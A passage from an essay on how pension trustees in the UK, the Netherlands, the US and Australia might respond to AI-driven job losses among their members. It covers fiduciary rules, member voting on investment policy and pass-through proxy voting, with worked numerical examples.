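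Lost work reduces retirement income more directly because contributions stop. If AI takes the customer service worker's job when she is 35 and she never pays in again, she will retire with about £58,000 instead of £157,000. That 63% loss is far larger than the effect of any ordinary investment decision. Trustees could call mass unemployment a financial risk to members' pensions in the ordinary sense of the word.

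They would have difficulty showing the credible connection. On the earlier estimate, one fund that refuses to finance AI reduces total AI investment by 0.02%, which is too little to be a credible way to keep the worker contributing until she is 65.

Prices give trustees no better reason to refuse, because AI could lower living costs. Suppose a pensioner spends £12,000 a year, a tenth of it on energy and half on services. If data centers raise energy prices by 20% and automation cuts service prices by 10%, she pays £240 more for energy and £600 less for services, which leaves her £360 a year better off. A test based on what pensions buy would therefore count in AI's favor, even if AI had left her without work for the previous 30 years.

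The test would count against AI in Kulveit and colleagues' severe outcome, where necessities become hard to afford, but refusing to invest would still be a poor remedy. Suppose AI would raise the pensioner's living costs by 2%, or £240 a year, and that withholding investment reduces this increase proportionally. One fund's refusal would save her about five pence a year, and refusal by every pension fund would save her about £7. But a return 0.2 percentage points lower throughout her career would cost her roughly £280 a year over a 25-year retirement.

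### What trustees of a young workforce could justify

The table gives the likely position under the DWP draft and under the Institute's bolder version for a hypothetical pension scheme at a customer service company. Its members are mostly in their twenties, with individual pots, 40 years of contributions ahead of them and jobs that AI may soon do.

| Decision | DWP draft | Impact Investing Institute's version |
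|---|---|---|
| Estimate members' pensions if many lose their jobs by 35 | Justified | Justified |
| Buy assets likely to gain if energy or housing becomes expensive | Justified with evidence | Justified with evidence |
| Hold more AI shares in case contributions stop early | Justified within a diversified portfolio | Justified within a diversified portfolio |
| Ask companies how many jobs AI has replaced | Justified if the answers bear on financial risk | Justified |
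| Exclude a few small automation companies to protect members' wages | Only under the Law Commission's test | Arguable |
| Exclude the whole AI sector to protect members' wages | Very hard to justify | Hard to justify |

Holding more AI shares follows from taking members' retirement seriously, though it may look perverse. Suppose the worker has a fifth of her pot in AI shares at 35, and they end up worth four times what they would have been worth had they matched the rest of the fund. If she has also lost her job to AI, she retires with £93,000 rather than £58,000. If the shares become worthless and she keeps working, she still has about £145,000. The shares pay off when she most needs the money, though they don't come close to replacing 30 years of contributions, let alone 30 years of wages.

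The Pensions Regulator's warning about hidden exposure applies here too. A scheme may already own that many AI shares. If its trustees buy more, members could be badly hurt by a crash that also puts them out of work.

Excluding a few automation companies would cost little, but under the DWP draft, trustees who did it to protect wages would be acting on a non-financial factor. They would need good reason to think members agreed, as they do now. The Institute's version would remove that condition and let trustees rely on their own view of members' economic well-being.

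Conway reports that the draft supports collaboration between schemes on systemic risks that none of them can manage alone. Trustees could jointly ask employers for figures on jobs replaced by AI, although a joint campaign to make competing companies automate more slowly could still break competition law.

They could also raise the problem of missing contributions with the government. The Institute's paper counts public policy work as a form of stewardship, and they could easily show how this work connects to members' pensions. If the state paid £2,080 a year into the pension of each worker displaced by AI, the customer service worker would retire with the full £157,000. Doing this for a million such workers would cost about £2.1 billion a year.

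## Asking members what they want: Dutch votes and Australia's opposite rule

Under the UK draft guidance, trustees would still decide what is good for members. They could also ask the members instead of guessing.

### Shareholder welfare and market value

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, agree with Milton Friedman that executives should run a company as its owners wish. Friedman wrote in 1970 that this would generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, but Hart and Zingales doubt that owners care only about money. People who hold shares also pay extra for electric cars and fair trade coffee, so they may want their companies to give up some profit too. Hart and Zingales argue that companies and fund managers should find out what their investors want, for example by letting them vote.

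Friedman's followers would answer that companies should earn the money and shareholders can then give it away. Hart and Zingales agree when the company would only be donating to charity, but not when the harm is hard to undo afterwards. For example, Walmart's shareholders may achieve more by stopping the company from selling high-capacity gun magazines than by spending the profits on gun control.

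In their model, a company can choose a dirty action that earns more but does damage d to outsiders, or a clean one that earns less and does none. A shareholder votes for the clean action if

π(dirty) − π(clean) < λd

where π is profit and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to harm done to others. Suppose an insurer's AI plan would save it $60 million and cost its staff $100 million in wages. A shareholder would vote against the plan if her λ were above 0.6. If AI became cheaper and the plan saved $90 million, λ would have to be above 0.9. And if the staff could find other jobs paying $70 million, the damage would fall to $30 million, and even a shareholder who cared about them as much as herself would vote for the plan.

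Money can also make up for lost wages more easily than for a mass shooting, so Friedman's argument is stronger here than in the Walmart case. If the staff lose $30 million and the insurer saves $60 million, shareholders could approve the plan on the condition that the insurer pays $30 million in severance. When other jobs are scarce, the savings are too small to cover the staff's losses.

### Why voting can work better than selling

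Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, compare selling shares and boycotting products with voting and engagement. They show that if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, voting produces the best result for society. Selling does so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, selling works better than voting, though neither usually produces the best result.

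A small shareholder needs so little goodwill to vote against the plan because, if her vote decides the matter, it affects the whole outcome while she bears only a tiny share of the cost. Someone who owns a millionth of the insurer would give up $60 by blocking the AI plan. If the staff had no other work, she would spare staff and shareholders together a net loss of $40 million. She would vote against the plan if preventing $1,000 of harm to others were worth more than 0.15 cents to her. The 2017 formula requires much more goodwill because it counts the harm only in proportion to her shareholding.

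This is a good argument for using votes, but it assumes that the question reaches the ballot and that ordinary investors, rather than founders or fund managers, control most of the votes.

### A binding vote at a Dutch pension fund

Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, the pension fund for Dutch retail workers, has let members decide part of its investment policy. Membership is compulsory, and members cannot switch to another fund. If investments do badly, the fund can cut pensions or raise contributions, so members had a financial stake in the decision.

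Bauer, Ruof and Smeets ran the first vote with the fund in June 2018 and reported it in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*. They invited 24,776 contributing members to decide whether the fund should add a fourth United Nations development goal, responsible consumption and production, to the three it already promoted in talks with companies. One of those three was "decent work and economic growth". The board guaranteed it would carry out the majority's choice. Of the 1,669 members who voted, 67.9% wanted the fourth goal and 10.8% did not. The fund held talks with 568 companies in 2019, up from 394 the year before.

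The researchers checked whether voters knew the vote was binding. Most (86%) did, and the survey corrected the others. Some voters were asked whether to add the goal and others whether to remove it, but both groups favored having it. Even among voters who expected the goal to lower returns, 57.7% favored it.

It is less clear whether members understood the cost. Only 14.8% expected lower returns, while 42.5% said they didn't know. Bauer and colleagues gave no cost figure because they thought it might steer the vote. Talking to more companies also costs little, so the vote is weak evidence of how much pension members would give up. When the researchers surveyed 3,186 members in 2020, 56.5% supported the extra talks, and 77.1% supported a new policy of investing more in companies that scored well on the goals.

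### The 2025 vote on impact investing

In early 2024, 49 randomly selected members of Pensioenfonds Detailhandel met for three days, heard from experts and wrote recommendations for the board. Their concerns included the position of workers and working conditions around the world, according to the fund's *Deelnemersdialoog* (2024), and the board agreed to sell the fund's holdings in the worst violators of human and labor rights.

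The assembly also wanted 10% of the fund in impact investments, here meaning loans to unlisted businesses for projects with a social or environmental purpose. The board capped the increase at 5% because of its fiduciary duties and put this smaller increase to a binding vote of all members. The table compares the result, reported in *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), with the 2018 vote.

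| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could vote | A sample of contributing members | All members, including retirees and former contributors |
| Votes | 1,669 | 13,691 |
| Response to emailed invitations | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| What more would mean | A fourth goal in talks with companies | 2–5% of the fund in impact investments, up from 1% |
| What voters learned about cost | Returns are not the only consideration | Returns may be lower and risk higher, which may affect pensions |
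| In favor of more | 67.9% | 41.5% |
| In favor of no increase | 10.8% | 31.3% |
| In favor of stopping | Not an option | 13.2% |
| No opinion | 21.2% | 14.0% |

Support was much lower in 2025, when the warning was clearer, but the question had also changed. Expansion still won because the board had promised to follow the most popular answer, even without a majority. The fund will raise its impact investments from about €300 million to as much as €1.5 billion, according to Impact Investor's *Pensioenfonds Detailhandel grows impact focus from 1% to 5%* (2025).

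The 41.5% probably overstates what members would have chosen unprompted. Just before voting, 60% of them were told that 85% of a group of fellow members wanted more impact investing. Seeing this figure raised support by about eight percentage points, and 36.9% of the voters who did not see it chose expansion. The group was the assembly, and the 85% came from a general question. Only 52.4% of the assembly had backed the specific target of 10%.

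Retirees were also overrepresented, making up more than half of the voters but only 13% of the membership. Bauer and colleagues adjusted the result for age, sex, income and membership status. But former contributors, about two-thirds of the membership, cast only about an eighth of the votes, so the adjusted result depends heavily on how well some 1,600 people represent all the others.

The three-day assembly may be more relevant to AI than either vote. The share of participants willing to accept lower returns barely changed, from 55.8% to 53.5%, but their reasons did. Before the meetings, 34.9% wanted to avoid harmful companies on principle, regardless of the effect, and 20.9% cared mainly about the effect. Afterwards the figures were 9.3% and 44.2%. Only 43 people answered both surveys, but if the pattern is general, a ban on AI shares might lose support as members learn more about it. A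 member who objects on principle doesn't mind that another investor will buy the shares, but one who cares about jobs would want to know how many the ban saves, which on the earlier estimates is very few. That member might prefer that the fund vote against layoffs or lend to businesses that employ people.

Members had this influence only because the board offered it. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets first looked for a large fund with no sustainable investments that would hold a binding vote, but found none. IPE reported that the Dutch parliament has also narrowly refused to let each member decide whether to convert their existing pension to a new system. The association of Dutch pension funds had argued that individual choice would end the solidarity the system depends on.

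A vote like the Dutch ones could help English trustees show that members share a concern, which is one of the Law Commission's two conditions. In the United States, a vote would help 401(k) committees less if the Labor Department removes the provision that lets them consider members' preferences.

### Choosing a voting policy at Vanguard and BlackRock

The largest index fund managers now let some investors choose how the manager votes their portion of a fund's shares. At Vanguard, nearly 22 million investors with nearly $4 trillion can choose among Vanguard's five policies:

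- follow the recommendations of each company's board;
- follow a "wealth-focused" policy from the advisory firm Egan-Jones, which rejects social and environmental proposals unless they directly contribute to the company's revenue;
- follow an ESG policy from Glass Lewis, which favors more disclosure on such issues;
- copy the way other shareholders vote; or
- follow the fund's own policy, which also applies to everyone who doesn't choose.

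More than half a million investors took part in 2026, over six times as many as the year before, but still little more than 2% of those eligible (Vanguard, 2026). In the eight funds for which Vanguard reported participation by value in 2025, the investors who took part held nearly $9 billion out of $264 billion, or 3.4%.

In 2025, 65% of participants chose a voting policy other than the fund's own default, and 17.6% chose the ESG policy (Vanguard, 2025). Among Vanguard's brokerage clients, 42% of those aged 44 or younger chose the ESG policy, compared with 17% of older clients. *Vanguard Finds Younger Investors Choose ESG Voting Policy at Twice the Rate* (Segal, 2026) reports that the ESG policy was again by far the most popular option among younger investors in 2026.

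These choices affect few votes so far. If index funds own 25% of an insurer, and their investors behave as Vanguard's did in 2025, the ESG policy would determine 0.15% of the insurer's votes. None of the five policies is specifically about work. A saver who wants a report on AI and jobs but has no interest in emissions targets must accept or reject the ESG policy as a whole.

BlackRock's program serves mostly institutions, though it now includes some individual investors in the United States. BlackRock reports that, as of June 30, 2026, clients could choose a voting policy for $3.96 trillion of the $8.79 trillion in its index share portfolios, and had done so for $923 billion. That is 23% of the eligible money, a far higher rate than Vanguard's, perhaps because institutions have staff who handle voting. The options include policies designed for public pension funds and for union plans, and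 clients with separate accounts can decide individual votes. A union fund concerned about automation could therefore express that concern in its votes much more precisely than a Vanguard saver can.

In a workplace plan, the employer often chooses the voting policy for the saver. Employers that sponsor retirement plans enrolled more than 100,000 savers in Vanguard's program in 2025. The insurer that is replacing the claims handler could select the policy used to vote the shares in her retirement savings on its own layoffs. After *Spence*, an employer that selected the ESG policy would also take a legal risk.

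Managers may soon cast fewer votes on their own judgment. In December 2026 the SEC said that managers of index funds and other passive strategies need not vote at all (Almazora, 2026, *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients*). They may also copy other shareholders' votes or pass the decision to investors. If a founder owns 30% of a company and index funds own another 30%, the founder's share of the votes cast rises to 43% when the index funds abstain. Passing votes to savers who don't use them could have the same result.

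### Australia's "best financial interests" duty

Australia has narrowed the definition of members' interests instead of asking members to define them. Since July 1, 2021, Parliament's Your Future, Your Super reforms have required trustees of superannuation funds, the country's compulsory workplace pensions, to act in members' "best financial interests". The law previously said "best interests".

The government was mainly worried about how funds spent members' money, including on advertising and sponsorship, so it also changed the burden of proof. If the regulator seeks a civil penalty, the trustee must produce evidence that it acted in members' best financial interests. The duty has no minimum threshold, so even a small payment needs a financial justification.

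The added word makes it hard for trustees to act on a vote like the Dutch one. Even if 80% of an Australian fund's members voted to accept lower returns to protect jobs, the trustees would still need evidence that the policy was in members' financial interests. Trustees can still consider working conditions or climate change where these affect returns. They can also offer a separate ethical option, so that members who want one can choose it individually and bear the cost themselves.

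The same reforms introduced an annual performance test, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the new wording. A default fund fails if its returns over several years trail a benchmark based on market indexes by more than half a percentage point a year. A fund that fails twice in a row may not accept new members. Thirteen of 76 default products failed the first test in 2021. One belonged to Christian Super, which avoided some investments on religious grounds, though such exclusions are only one possible cause of poor returns. Christian Super merged with another ethical fund the following year.

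For trustees worried about AI, the test may matter more than the duty. Suppose a fund has half its money in shares and excludes AI companies that make up 20% of the share index. If those companies beat the rest by 10 percentage points a year, the fund falls one point behind its benchmark, twice the permitted margin. If it excluded only a few small companies, it would stay well within the margin.

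The duty has been prominent in disputes over spending. In 2024 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the funds, ordered independent reviews of two construction industry funds linked to a union, partly because of concerns about their spending. Disputes of this kind are closer to the law's original purpose than disputes over which shares to hold.

### Whose votes would count

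Votes attached to savings could replace some of the economic influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, but savings are very unequal. The Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances found that 54% of American families had a retirement account. Among those families, the median balance was about $87,000 and the average about $334,000, because a minority of large accounts hold much of the money. Mark Zuckerberg's Meta shares, valued at $67.6 billion in McRitchie's complaint, are worth as much as about 615,000 accounts the size of the claims handler's.

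Voting choice programs weight votes by the money each person has invested, so the result reflects this inequality. People also lose votes as they spend their savings. If the claims handler loses her job and withdraws $30,000 a year to live on, her $110,000 will run out in less than four years without investment growth, leaving her with no votes when she has most reason to use them.

The Dutch fund counts members equally, and in 2025 it included people who no longer worked in retail. A shop assistant who lost her job to AI would keep her vote for as long as the fund owed her a pension. This protects displaced workers much better, but it is less fair to long-term members. Someone who worked in a shop for one summer has as much say over the fund as someone who has paid in for 40 years and will depend on it in retirement.

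Neither system includes people who have never had a pension, such as the 23-year-old graduate whom no insurer hired. Australia's compulsory system covers nearly all employees, but membership also depends on having had a job. As fewer young people find work, a workplace fund's membership would grow older and more dependent on investment returns.

Even members who lose their jobs might not vote for restraint. Hart and Zingales mention that a General Motors shareholder who works at General Motors may prefer high wages to maximum profit. Once dismissed, she may depend mainly on her savings and care more about a higher return than about jobs she can no longer get. The Dutch votes did not test this, since neither covered AI or members' own jobs. To find out, a fund could hold a similar vote while most of its members still have work. It would need to tell them roughly what each option would cost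 their pensions and how many jobs it could expect to save.
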